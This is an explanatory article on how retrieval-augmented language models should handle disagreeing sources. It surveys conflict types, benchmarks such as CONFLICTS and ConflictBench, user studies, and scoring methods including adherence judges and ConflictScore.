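# How language models should answer when their sources disagree

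## Why sources disagree and why one rule for answering is not enough

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to a language model's input to help it answer. A language model is a program that learns to produce text from large amounts of text, and without retrieval it can draw only on what it learned in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) gave the method its name. The paper combined the knowledge in a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, with a collection of text that engineers can replace with a newer one as facts change. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now have search modes that do this with live web pages.

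A search engine takes the user's question and returns a ranked list of pages, about ten if the system uses Google's first page of results. Most pages are too long to pass on whole, so the system cuts them down. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) divided each page's text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and kept the window most similar to the question. The model then received the question and, for each page, the web address, title, Google's short snippet, publication date if there was one, and the chosen window. It wrote one answer, with citations to the pages it had used.

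That last step leaves readers less able to compare sources themselves. Someone scrolling through ten links can notice that two pages differ and decide which to believe. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) counted 9 to 10 results per query on Google's ordinary results page but a median of 3 cited sources in answers from OpenAI's search model. If such an answer gives one figure without comment, the reader can't tell from it that another page gave a different one.

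### Conflict between sources and conflict with memory

Researchers use the term "knowledge conflict" for more than one situation. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) describes three types. In context-memory conflict, text in the model's input contradicts what the model learned in training. In inter-context conflict, parts of the input text contradict one another. In intra-memory conflict, the model answers differently when a user rewords the same question. According to the survey, researchers have studied context-memory conflict the most. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) still divides the field in the same way.

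A question from *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) can lead to two kinds of conflict. It asks which game most recently won the Spiel des Jahres, a German board-game award. In 2023 the answer was Dorfromantik. A model whose training ended in 2022 has learned some earlier winner, so a page that names Dorfromantik contradicts what the model learned. If the search returns one page from 2022 and one from 2023, each naming that year's winner as the latest, the pages contradict each other regardless of what the model learned.

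Conflicts between a source and a model's memory also need a different remedy from conflicts between sources. A builder can handle the first kind with a fixed preference, for instance by telling the model to use only the text it is given. That instruction doesn't help when the disagreement is within the text. This discussion is about conflicts between sources, but memory always plays some part in them. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers gave models evidence both for and against something the models had already learned. The models tended to stick with what they had learned. A model's training can therefore determine which of two sources it follows, without the answer showing this.

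### Two simple rules and three questions

Neither of the two obvious rules, always stating only the best answer or always reporting every answer the model finds, works for every question. Three questions from the benchmark by Cattan and colleagues are enough to show this.

In search results for "How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage?", one page listed 37 as the current total and another listed 38. A third counted 32 countries up to 2022 and added three more, for a total of 35. The totals differ because the pages were written at different times and the number has grown. In this case it is right to pick one answer, and it should be the most recent. The most confident wording is a poor guide, since a page can stay online with the word "currently" on it long after the count has changed. Presenting 35, 37 and 38 as rival claims would suggest a controversy that does not exist, though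 the answer can mention the older figures if it marks them as old.

Sources can also disagree because the question is ambiguous, as with "Who has the biggest airport?" King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia covers the largest area, while Hartsfield-Jackson in Atlanta handles the most passengers. A model that names only one of them misleads a reader who had the other measure in mind. Checking the pages' dates or reliability would not help, because both pages are right. The model should name both airports and say which measure each one leads.

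Cattan and colleagues took the question "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" from an earlier collection of contested questions. The sources argue for opposite sides, so if the model picks an answer, it takes a side on the reader's behalf. Reporting both answers is better, but presenting them as parts of one larger answer, as suited the airports, would hide the fact that each side thinks the other is wrong. The reader needs to know that there is a debate and what each side argues.

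Even if the second rule required a date and source for every answer, readers would still have to judge between the answers, which takes time even when the question is settled. The rule would also present mistakes as legitimate positions. For example, one page in the benchmark gives the correct release date for season 5 of the television series *Prison Break*, April 4, 2017, while another gives May 30, 2017, which is when the season ended. Listing both dates, even with good citations, would make the wrong one seem more credible than it should.

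Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) state in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. Cattan and colleagues sort the reasons into five conflict types (no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions or research outcomes, outdated information, and misinformation) and give the expected style of answer for each.

A single question can need more than one rule. *Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "What is the effect of aspartame?", where sources may agree on some effects of the sweetener and disagree about others, such as a higher risk of cancer. A good answer states the agreed effects plainly and marks only the others as disputed.

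### How often sources disagree

In the best-known measurement of how often sources conflict, Liu and colleagues built a dataset called QACC (Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts) and found that up to 25% of unambiguous questions bring back conflicting contexts from Google Search. This suggests that conflicts are not rare, so a builder has less reason to settle for one rule and put up with its failures.

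For that number, Liu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which sources should conflict least. The questions began as real Google queries. In *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) had annotators search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of them, and more than half turned out to have several. The release date of the first Harry Potter film, for example, could be 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, or 16 November, when it reached cinemas. Liu and colleagues dropped the questions labelled "ambiguous" and kept only the 1,510 that supposedly had a single answer.

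The researchers fetched up to ten Google results for each question. A crowd worker who had passed a qualification exam then checked whether different results led to different answers. They did for 29% of questions in the dataset's training portion, 19% in the development portion and 25% in the test portion. One question in ten had at least three distinct answers, and 3% had at least four. For example, the results for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album included July 2, 2011; June 17, 2003; and the end of the 2010s. Results conflicted for almost 40% of questions that began with "how", compared with about 20% of those that began with "who".

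The figure needs qualification because it relies on a broad definition of conflict. A question counts as conflicting whenever any two results, each read alone, would lead someone to different answers. Liu and colleagues chose this definition on purpose, since answers that merely differ can also confuse a model, but it includes cases that are not contradictions. They also worked from Google's snippets, which can make sources appear to disagree when they don't. For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Cattan and colleagues found snippets with 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events, such as the founding of particular divisions and the first car releases.

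The labels are also somewhat noisy. Each question had one annotator, and when an author rechecked 50 of them, agreement on whether a conflict existed had a Cohen's kappa of 0.615 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Questions counted as "unambiguous" if annotators had found only one answer on Wikipedia. Min and colleagues point out that ambiguity depends on the body of evidence as well as on the question, so some of QACC's conflicts may come from second readings of the question that appear only on the wider web.

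The 25% figure is therefore a fair estimate of how often a model faces differing answers to a simple factual question, but it is probably too high for how often web pages truly contradict each other. The rate could be higher in a working system, because users also ask the ambiguous and contested questions that QACC leaves out.

A stricter test gives a much lower number. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) reports on a random sample of 700 facts from Wikipedia. A tool called CLAIRE flagged 44 of them as possibly inconsistent with other Wikipedia text, and human checkers confirmed 23. That is about 3.3% of all facts, plus or minus 1.7 points, and it is a lower bound because the tool may miss cases. In AmbigQA, the dataset that supplied QACC's questions, 4.0% of examples contradicted other Wikipedia text. The gap between 4% and 25%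 comes partly from the definitions. Some of it must also come from the material, since ten web pages have different publishers and dates, while Wikipedia's editors try to keep one encyclopedia consistent.

Nachshoni and colleagues say that conflicts are infrequent in arbitrary texts, so they turned to fact-checking datasets to find enough of them. This is compatible with QACC, because a search engine selects pages that bear on the same question. Two passages picked at random seldom address the same fact, so they have little chance to contradict each other.

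### Datasets built around one cause

Before 2025, researchers mostly studied disagreement one cause at a time, and their datasets still supply much of the test material.

In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. For example, "Where do we rank among the world's largest cities?" has different answers in Tokyo and Shanghai. They estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, the set of Google queries behind AmbigQA, have answers that depend on time or place.

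Vu and colleagues' FreshQA dataset deals with changing facts. Its 600 questions fall into four groups: those whose answers never change, those whose answers change over years, those whose answers change within a year, and those based on a false premise.

*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) uses Wikipedia's disambiguation pages to generate 36,098 questions about different people, places and things that share a name. For example, a search for "When is ACL 2024?" brings up both a music festival in Austin and a computational linguistics conference. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a set of contested yes/no questions written by GPT-4 and paired with real web pages on each side. The question about human goodness comes from this set. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) has 253 test items, built from Wikipedia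 articles that editors had marked as inconsistent. Each item has two passages that contradict each other and deserve equal trust. In one, the passages differ on whether two or three monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse.

The projects define a good answer in incompatible ways because each focused on one kind of disagreement. Hou and colleagues mark an answer about the monks as correct only if it contains both numbers, makes the contradiction clear and shows no preference. Vu and colleagues give credit only for a confident and definitive answer, so an even-handed one would fail on their questions. Lee and colleagues consider an answer complete if it pairs every fact with the right entity among those that share a name, and they regard merging several facts without identifying the entities as the most problematic outcome. Wan and colleagues wanted to learn which evidence swayed a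 model, so they extracted only a yes or no from the models they tested, which left no room for a balanced summary. Tuning a system to any one of these tests would teach it habits that count as errors on another.

A builder also cannot choose the rule by looking at the question alone. Cattan and colleagues assembled their benchmark, CONFLICTS, from 458 queries in FreshQA, SituatedQA, QACC and ConflictingQA. Human experts had to read the search results for each query to establish whether the sources disagreed, and why. Cattan and colleagues considered and rejected labeling queries by origin, which would have counted every FreshQA query as a case of outdated information. A search about a changing fact may return ten pages that are all up to date and therefore do not conflict.

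## The kinds of disagreement and the answer each calls for

Cattan and colleagues define five conflict types by how the retrieved answers relate to each other. For each type, they prescribe an expected behaviour, the style a good answer should have. All the queries in this table come from their paper.

| Conflict type | How the sources relate | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | The answers are equivalent, apart from wording or level of detail | "When did the Titanic set sail?" One page gives Wednesday 10 April 1912, another just April 1912 | State the answer directly, without alternatives or doubt |
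| Complementary information | The answers refer to different things, and one person could accept them all | "What is the meaning of CI in police?" It can stand for Confidential Informant or Circle Inspector | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | The answers are incompatible, and the sources argue for different sides or report contradictory findings | "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" One page calls it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes, another advises people with diabetes against it | Make the debate explicit and summarise each side neutrally |
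| Outdated information | The answers are incompatible because the facts changed | "Do Tesla and X Corp. have the same CEO?" Older articles say yes, newer ones say no | Give the most recent answer; mentioning the older ones is optional |
| Misinformation | The answers are incompatible, and at least one source is probably false or misleading | "When did season 5 of prison break come out?" One page gives the date of the last episode | Disregard the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

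Pages that touch on the topic without answering the question do not count as disagreeing sources. One result for the Titanic query reports that the ship dropped anchor at Queenstown in Ireland on 11 April 1912. A model that mistook this for a rival sailing date would report a conflict that does not exist. For "Where do peaches come from?", some pages trace the fruit to China, while one writer recalls that the best peaches they ever ate came from a farm in Placerville, California. The model should answer China and leave Placerville out.

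### Could one person accept every answer?

Complementary information and conflicting opinions are easy to confuse, because in both cases the sources give different answers and none is plainly wrong. To tell them apart, Cattan and colleagues had annotators ask whether the same person could plausibly agree with everything the sources claim. Someone can accept that "CI" stands for both Confidential Informant and Circle Inspector, so those answers are complementary. But someone who recommends fasting as a treatment for diabetes can't also believe that people with diabetes should avoid it, so those opinions conflict. The model should merge complementary answers and report conflicting opinions as a dispute.

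The test is easy to misapply, because agreeing that both sides of a debate have a point can be mistaken for accepting both conclusions. At least one model seems to have made this mistake. Khatri and colleagues broke the five types down into yes/no questions for "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. One question was whether all the different answers could be correct at once. On a small development set, the model Jev 1.13 gave "yes" an average probability of 0.81 for complementary queries and 0.69 for contested ones. It then labelled 89 of the 102 contested test queries as complementary.

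Khatri and colleagues also tried a version that checks whether the topic is contested before it checks compatibility. All 11 models they tested were more accurate with this order than with the original, but none did significantly better than when it chose directly among the five definitions. A builder who writes the test into a prompt should therefore spell out that "accept" means accepting the conclusions, and try the wording on contested questions first.

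The pages retrieved for the query "How many people have been on the International Space Station?" include totals of 244 as of September 2021, 258 as of May 2022 and 279 as of March 2024.

1. Do the pages differ by more than wording or detail? They do, so this is not a case of no conflict.
2. Could one person accept all the answers? Each number was right on its date, so someone could believe all three pages. But the user asked for the total so far, and there is only one of those. As answers to that question the numbers exclude one another, which rules out complementary information.
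3. Do the sources argue for different sides or report contradictory findings? No, they only count at different times.
4. Was each answer true at some point? Yes, so the type is outdated information.

The check in step 4 comes from *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to separate conflicts caused by facts changing over time from misinformation. It also works for *Prison Break*. May 30, 2017 was never the season's release date, so the page that gives that date is wrong, not just out of date.

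Cattan and colleagues accept an answer to the space station query that gives 279 as of March 2024 and then mentions 258 and 244 as older figures. They reject one that gives 258 as of May 2022 and adds that other sources put the number above 260, because it presents old counts as a disagreement. Both answers cite real pages, and the difference lies in how they relate the numbers to one another. (A later section explains how a judge scores this.)

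### Building the CONFLICTS benchmark

CONFLICTS has 458 queries, of which 162 come from ConflictingQA, 146 from SituatedQA (105 geographic and 41 temporal), 95 from FreshQA and 55 from QACC. ConflictingQA came with web pages, and for the other queries Cattan and colleagues took the top ten Google results. After processing, queries have 9.2 results on average, and each result includes one 512-token segment of its page.

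Two annotators with linguistic expertise independently labelled each query and wrote a short reason for their choice. If the type implied a single right answer (no conflict, outdated information or misinformation), they also wrote down that answer. They then met to settle their differences, and a third expert reviewed the result. Reading nine or ten page segments per query is slow, so the annotators also saw the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave from each page alone. If it answered "Zoroastrianism" from every page when asked about Persia's religion before Islam, they could quickly see that the sources agreed. They were told to treat these answers as optional hints and to ignore any that looked invented.

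Annotators could also choose "Other" or "No relevant sources". Cattan and colleagues removed the 18 queries marked "No relevant sources". Annotators never chose "Other", and Cattan and colleagues take this as a sign that the five types are sufficient. The evidence is fairly weak, since most of the queries came from existing datasets built around ambiguity, changing facts or contested topics, and the scheme has a type for each. Queries from a company's internal documents might fit the types less well.

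The final labels for the 458 queries are no conflict (161), complementary information (115), conflicting opinions or research outcomes (115), outdated information (62) and misinformation (5). Cattan and colleagues describe 297 of the queries, or 65%, as conflicting, but that total includes the 115 with complementary information, whose answers are compatible by definition. Only the other 182, about 40% of all the queries, have answers that one person could not accept together.

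These shares don't measure how often each type occurs in practice. Cattan and colleagues chose their source datasets because the questions tend to produce conflicts, and they warn that the distribution reflects this choice. More than a third of the queries are contested questions from ConflictingQA, which is surely a larger share than a typical search service receives. An average score over the whole benchmark depends on this mix, so a builder whose users mostly ask settled questions should look at the results for each type separately.

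Only five queries involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues suggest that false claims seldom reach the first ten results because search engines push low-quality pages down. A system that searches a forum archive or a shared drive has no such filter and may retrieve more false claims. Five queries are also too few for a reliable score, since one changed verdict moves it by 20 percentage points.

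### Cases on the border

The Toyota query shows that the type of disagreement can depend on how much text the model is given. A reader with only the snippets could reasonably conclude that some of the pages are wrong. With the full articles, the query looks like a case of complementary information, and a good answer would describe what happened in each year. This is why Cattan and colleagues extracted text from the pages themselves. A model given only snippets will encounter apparent contradictions that fuller text would resolve, and instructions about conflict types cannot supply the missing context.

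For "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?", one page says that bus lanes might make the bus faster than driving. Another cites a study in which driving got Americans to work twice as fast. The answer depends on the city, and one person can believe both pages, so the query counts as complementary rather than as a debate between yes and no. The model should say what the answer depends on, such as the route, the time of day and parking availability.

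The same reasoning could apply to some questions that Cattan and colleagues treat as disputes. Their example of a query that calls for a balanced summary of opposing arguments is "Is unlimited vacation time beneficial for employees?" Yet one person could easily accept that such a policy helps some employees and leads others to take less time off. The difference seems to be whether the pages contain arguments for a conclusion or descriptions of conditions, and one query can return both. In such cases, how the query is classified matters less than usual, because a good summary of the arguments would contain much the same material as a good account of the conditions.

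The origin of the hot dog is an odder case, because the benchmark places this question of fact under conflicting opinions. Frankfurt and Vienna both claim to be the birthplace of the sausage that preceded it, and historians have not settled the matter. None of the pages is out of date, and nobody can show which claim is false. Cattan and colleagues include "lack of historical consensus" in their definition for this reason. Whether a question belongs to this type depends on whether the available evidence settles it, so the word "opinions" in the type's name is misleading.

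The query's wording also makes it hard to assign a single label. Its exact text is "Where did the style hot dog originated?", which might be a garbled question about the Chicago-style hot dog. Cattan and colleagues mark an answer as wrong if it covers only that variety, which dates from the Great Depression. The answer they accept reports the dispute between the two European cities and then adds the Chicago story. In effect, they treat the query as both contested and ambiguous, though they label it only as contested.

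The line between misinformation and conflicting opinions depends on what the annotator considers settled. The prompt that Cattan and colleagues use to have models classify conflicts illustrates misinformation with an example about the capital of Israel, where one source "correctly" gives Jerusalem and another "incorrectly" gives Tel Aviv. Governments disagree about the status of Jerusalem, so another annotator might well have labelled the example as conflicting opinions. The expected answer would then be an account of the dispute rather than the name of one city. Anyone who adapts the prompt would do better to use an uncontested example.

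### Coarser and finer groupings

Other researchers classify disagreements differently, and some of their choices change the answer a model should give. Yang and colleagues use six types. The model must find one correct answer for misinformation, conflicts over time, and "inferential" conflicts, in which it can reach the right conclusion only by reasoning across several pieces of evidence. It must write a balanced summary for ambiguity (several people or things share a name), opposing perspectives, and granularity.

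The two schemes call for different answers when sources differ only in their level of detail. In one kind of example from Yang and colleagues, two lines of medical reasoning lead to different diagnoses, one a broad syndrome and the other the specific germ behind it. Both are right, and the model should give both and explain that they fit together. Cattan and colleagues treat a difference in detail as no conflict and ask for one direct answer. That works for the Titanic, where the full date includes the vaguer one. But a patient who has read both diagnoses may not realise that they describe the same illness, so the longer answer is more useful there.

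*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses only three groups: ambiguity, counterfactual evidence and divergent opinions. Its benchmark, ConflictBench, has 2,293 items converted from existing datasets. Counterfactual evidence accounts for 1,208 of these, or 53%, because the datasets include many passages that researchers altered or wrote to be false, such as one that names Joe Biden as the author of *Dreams From My Father*. In CONFLICTS, which uses pages as the search engine returned them, misinformation makes up about 1%. The difference shows how much a benchmark's mix depends on how it was built. Neither figure measures how common falsehood is online.

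ConflictBench has no group for outdated information. Liu and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with "What is the population of Cleveland, Wisconsin?", for which the passages give numbers from different dates. A system that treats this as ambiguity will list every figure as an equally good answer, whereas under the five-type scheme it would give the latest one. The coarser grouping does suit ConflictBench's purpose, which is to detect whether some documents support a claim while others contradict it. Even so, when the team checked 50 errors by hand, 28 came from faulty labels in the data, some of them caused by answers that had since gone out of date.

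### What readers prefer

Cattan and colleagues describe the expected behaviours as an approximation of how a person would typically handle each kind of conflict. They based these behaviours on earlier technical papers and their own judgement, without asking readers. Several user studies are relevant to parts of the scheme, though none tested it directly.

The evidence is strongest for summarizing opposing opinions neutrally. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 people in the United States rated AI answers on 20 divisive policy issues. The balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average approval was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that argued for a participant's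 own side scored about 0.75, and answers that argued for the opposing side scored below 0.5. Participants therefore approved of balanced answers slightly less than answers favoring their own side, but rated them almost as fair.

Some participants objected strongly to balanced answers, though the averages don't show it. On abortion, conservative participants approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who object to any mention of the other view. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". The models in the study wrote from their own knowledge rather than from conflicting sources, so the study shows that readers accept a balanced format, but it doesn't show that a model can write a balanced answer that is faithful to its sources.

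Readers also notice missing viewpoints more easily than mistakes. For *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses*, Łajewska, Balog and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments, each asking crowd workers to rate hand-written answers to ten questions. In one, the answers differed in how many viewpoints they covered and how evenly, and the workers noticed the differences. In the other, some answers contained factual errors or had a missing or invalid source. The workers did not recognise the errors, and the bad sources did not lower their confidence, even though the researchers had made the flaws easy to detect. Satisfaction ratings are therefore a poor check on how a system handles misinformation. For example, a reader who does not know when *Prison Break* returned may be satisfied with an answer that lists both dates.

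In principle, people want a chatbot to discriminate between sources. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 299 American chatbot users. In the survey's second wave, 96% agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Across both waves, 84% agreed that it should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it. This fits the instruction to disregard inaccurate pages. However, the survey's examples told people which answer was right or which source was reliable, and a working system has to determine that itself.

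For complementary information, a model could ask the user which reading they meant instead of guessing. Cattan and colleagues considered this but chose a merged answer because they wanted one approach that would work for every type. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) notes that people who rate answers may prefer a complete but presumptuous answer to a clarifying question. That preference counts against asking, but it doesn't support merging, since a presumptuous answer picks one reading and ignores the rest. It would name only one airport as the biggest, which is the mistake the expected behaviour is meant to prevent.

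Showing a disagreement can also leave readers feeling that they need more information. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw an AI summary next to user reviews. When the two agreed, 89.3% said they had enough information, compared with 80.6% when they conflicted. Looking further is reasonable if the conflict is real, but it wastes the reader's time if the model has mistaken outdated information for a current disagreement. The study showed two separate sources, though, and a single answer that explains why its sources differ might leave fewer people unsatisfied.

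*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) still lists the effect of conflicting AI answers on users' trust and decisions as a subject for future research. The missing experiment would compare a merged answer, a debate and a single verdict on the same set of conflicting pages, and test which serves people best for each type of disagreement. Until someone runs it, the expected behaviours are sensible conventions that a builder can depart from with good reason.

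### One label for several disagreements

CONFLICTS gives each query exactly one type, but sources can agree on some points and differ on others, as they do on the effects of aspartame. A model that receives only the label "conflicting opinions" may report a debate even on points where the sources agree. It is safer to decide how to handle each claim separately and use the query's label only for the answer's overall structure.

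Misclassifying a disagreement does the most harm when one position has much better support. In September 2025, Liu and colleagues asked the answer engine Perplexity "Should we all get vaccinated?" It strongly recommended vaccination for everyone, although some of the documents it retrieved described exceptions such as severe allergies. These documents complement each other, because one person can accept both the recommendation and the exceptions. The answer should therefore state the recommendation and then say whom it does not cover. Because vaccination is a heated topic, a model might instead classify the documents as conflicting opinions and write a neutral debate.

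Other scientific questions involve incompatible findings, and the scheme gives too little guidance on how to answer them. Cattan and colleagues put "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?" in the same type as the question about human goodness and prescribe a neutral summary for both. At one point they limit this to "authoritative perspectives", but the definition has no rule for weighing evidence. If several large trials point one way and a single small one points the other, a summary that gives both findings equal space would mislead the reader despite its neutral tone, a problem known as false balance.

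The user studies suggest treating disputes about values differently from disputes about facts. The support for balanced answers comes from disputes about values, since Stray and colleagues deliberately asked whether people favour carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. On factual questions, the people Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed wanted reliable sources to count for more. A builder can follow both findings by splitting this type of disagreement in two. The model would set out each side's case in its own terms when values conflict, and when findings conflict it would report the disagreement and say how much evidence supports each result.

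## How to score an answer drawn from disagreeing sources

In one example from Cattan and colleagues, a model gives two release dates for season 5 of *Prison Break*. It first says, correctly, that the season premiered on April 4, 2017, and then says that it "was released on May 30, 2017". Each sentence cites a page that gives that date. The answer includes the right date, but a reader can't tell from it when the season came out. Cattan and colleagues mark it as a failure because the model tried to reconcile two pages when one of them was wrong.

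This answer would pass checks for both correctness and support. A test for disagreeing sources also has to check how the answer handles the disagreement.

### Grounding, answer recall and adherence

Cattan and colleagues use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output, to give each answer up to three scores.

Grounding measures whether the retrieved documents support the statements in the answer. The judge labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or free of factual information. The score is the number of supported sentences divided by the number that contain factual information. The *Prison Break* answer gets two out of two.

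Answer recall measures whether the answer includes the gold answer, which human annotators wrote. It applies only to the 228 queries in CONFLICTS that have a single correct answer. A judge decides whether the gold answer is included, because an exact string match would reject correct answers that are worded differently. The *Prison Break* answer also passes this test because it contains the right date.

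Adherence is the share of answers that follow the expected behaviour for their conflict type. The judge gets a different prompt for each type, containing the query, a description of the type and its expected behaviour, two or three examples of good and bad answers, and the answer to be judged. The judge replies yes or no. Of the three scores, the *Prison Break* answer fails only on adherence.

The same system can get very different scores. Cattan and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a plain prompt asking for a concise answer with citations. Its grounding was 96.8% and its answer recall 92.1%, but its adherence was only 65.7%. About a third of its answers handled the sources wrongly, even though nearly every sentence had support.

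High adherence doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. Suppose a model had replied only that the season came out on May 30, 2017, which is wrong. The reply is clear and direct, and the adherence prompt includes neither the search results nor the gold answer, so a judge without other information about the date could pass it. Answer recall would catch the mistake. Contested questions, however, have no gold answer to check against. If the sources contain three positions and the answer summarises only two of them, all three scores can be perfect.

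*From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tightens two of these definitions in a set of measures called CATS (Conflict-Aware Trust Score). For recall, the answer must adopt the gold answer as its conclusion. If the right number is 1,759, an answer that mentions a document with that number but settles on 658 gets no credit. For grounding, CATS splits the answer into claims and counts a claim only if the answer cites a document that supports it. But the grounding prompt instructs the judge to look only for support and ignore any conflict between documents, so this score can't show whether the answer hid a disagreement.

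Combining such scores into one number can hide serious failures, as an example from Mishra and colleagues shows. Their benchmark includes questions whose documents can't support any answer, where the model should refuse. One of their combined scores gives every conflict type equal weight. A system that refused exactly when it should and wrote nothing usable the rest of the time would still get 0.400 out of 1. In their main results they report the components separately, which is better for anyone who needs to know what to fix.

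### ConflictScore

Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore (June 2026) to find claims on which the documents disagree. Earlier measures such as FActScore treat all the documents as one body of evidence, so a claim counts as supported if any document backs it. ConflictScore keeps the documents apart:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. A language model compares each claim with each document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it.
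3. A program combines the labels into two numbers, CS-C and CS-R.

CS-C (ConflictScore-Count) is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. CS-R (ConflictScore-Ratio) also takes account of how many documents are on each side. For each claim it is

contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and the program then takes the mean over all claims. Lower is better for both numbers.

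In one worked example, an answer about internet protocols makes a single claim, that IPv6 is not fundamentally more secure than IPv4. One document supports it and five contradict it. CS-C is 1, because the only claim is in conflict, and CS-R is 5/6, or 0.83. FActScore would give this answer full marks because of the one supporting document. When Liu and colleagues fed the result back to the model, it rewrote the answer to include both the security advantages described in most of the documents and the risk described in the remaining one.

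The labelling step is designed to favour qualified statements. A document that supports only part of a claim still counts as supporting it. On the vaccination question from the previous section, an answer that includes the exceptions gets support from all the documents, while a recommendation without them conflicts with the documents that describe them.

The method takes a lot of computation because it compares every claim with every document. Checking ten claims against ten documents takes 100 comparisons. Giving the model all the documents at once is faster, but Liu and colleagues warn that models then tend to merge or overlook contradictory details.

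### How well it detects conflicts

Liu and colleagues tested the labelling on ConflictBench, where each item pairs a claim with several documents and the labeller decides whether the documents conflict over the claim. Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled 93.5% of the items correctly. It identified 90.1% of the items with a conflict and 97.7% of those without one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also right about 93% of the time.

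The 97.7% is inflated by easy items. Of the 1,013 items without a conflict, 934 combine a claim with one document that supports it and two random documents from other questions. A labeller can easily tell that a page about something else doesn't contradict the claim. The other 79 items come from ConflictingQA and use real web pages about the question. On those, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right 83.5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 70.9%. A builder whose system retrieves ten pages on one topic should expect a false alarm rate closer to those on the 79 items.

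In the hand check mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues examined 50 of the measured errors, about a third of the total, and found that 28 came from faulty labels rather than mistakes by the labeller. If the same proportion held for all the errors, the true accuracy would be about 97%. This estimate is optimistic because nobody rechecked the items counted as correct, and a wrong decision can match a wrong label.

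Of the other 22 errors, 11 involved a document that contradicted itself. For example, one page reports research suggesting that cats can read human emotions but concludes that there is no scientific evidence for it. The dataset labels this page as supporting the claim that cats understand emotions, while the model chose "contradicts". A careful reader could defend either label. Another 6 errors were plain mistakes of inference, and 5 came from confusing people or things with similar names.

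These results apply to detecting conflicts. They don't show that an answer with a lower CS-C or CS-R is better, and for some conflict types it isn't.

### When a low score rewards the wrong answer

Return to the count of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, and suppose that the system retrieves one current page with a total of 38 and two old pages with 35 and 37. The right answer is "38". One document supports it and two contradict it, which gives a CS-R of 2/3, or 0.67. Applying the same formulas to some other possible answers produces this table:

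| Answer | CS-C | CS-R | Follows the expected behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 countries | 1 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 37 countries | 1 | 0.67 | No, it is out of date |
| 35, 37 or 38 countries, depending on the source | 0 | 0 | No, it presents old figures as rivals |
| 50 countries | 0 | 1 | No, no page gives this number |

The correct answer and the outdated one get identical scores because the calculation counts the documents on each side but doesn't use their dates. The vague answer gets the best possible score if the labeller treats it as one claim that each page partly supports. If the first step splits it into three claims, one for each number, every claim is in conflict and the score is as bad as for "38". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how finely the model splits the answer.

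The invented figure of 50 shows why CS-C needs a grounding check. By this definition, a claim that no document supports is not in conflict, so CS-C is 0. The length of an answer also affects CS-R. If the answer "38" also included two undisputed facts about the topic, its CS-R would fall from 0.67 to 0.22, even though the disputed number would be handled the same way.

ConflictScore is still useful for contested questions, where committing to one side is a mistake, and it can warn a builder that an answer contains a disputed claim. But using it to rank answers of every type would reward hedging on questions with a settled answer. It also gives every document equal weight, so a conspiracy site counts as much as an official register. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weighting documents by reliability, which would help with false pages. The weights would also have to reflect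 dates to help with old figures.

### How far to trust the judges

Adherence does take the conflict type into account, but it depends on a judge's opinion. Cattan and colleagues compared their judge with human judgments of 100 answers and found that it was right on 89%. This figure can't be interpreted without knowing how many of the answers were good. If people approve 90 answers out of 100, a judge that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time, even though it can't recognise bad answers.

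Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A judge that always agrees with people has a kappa of 1, and one that does no better than chance has a kappa of 0.

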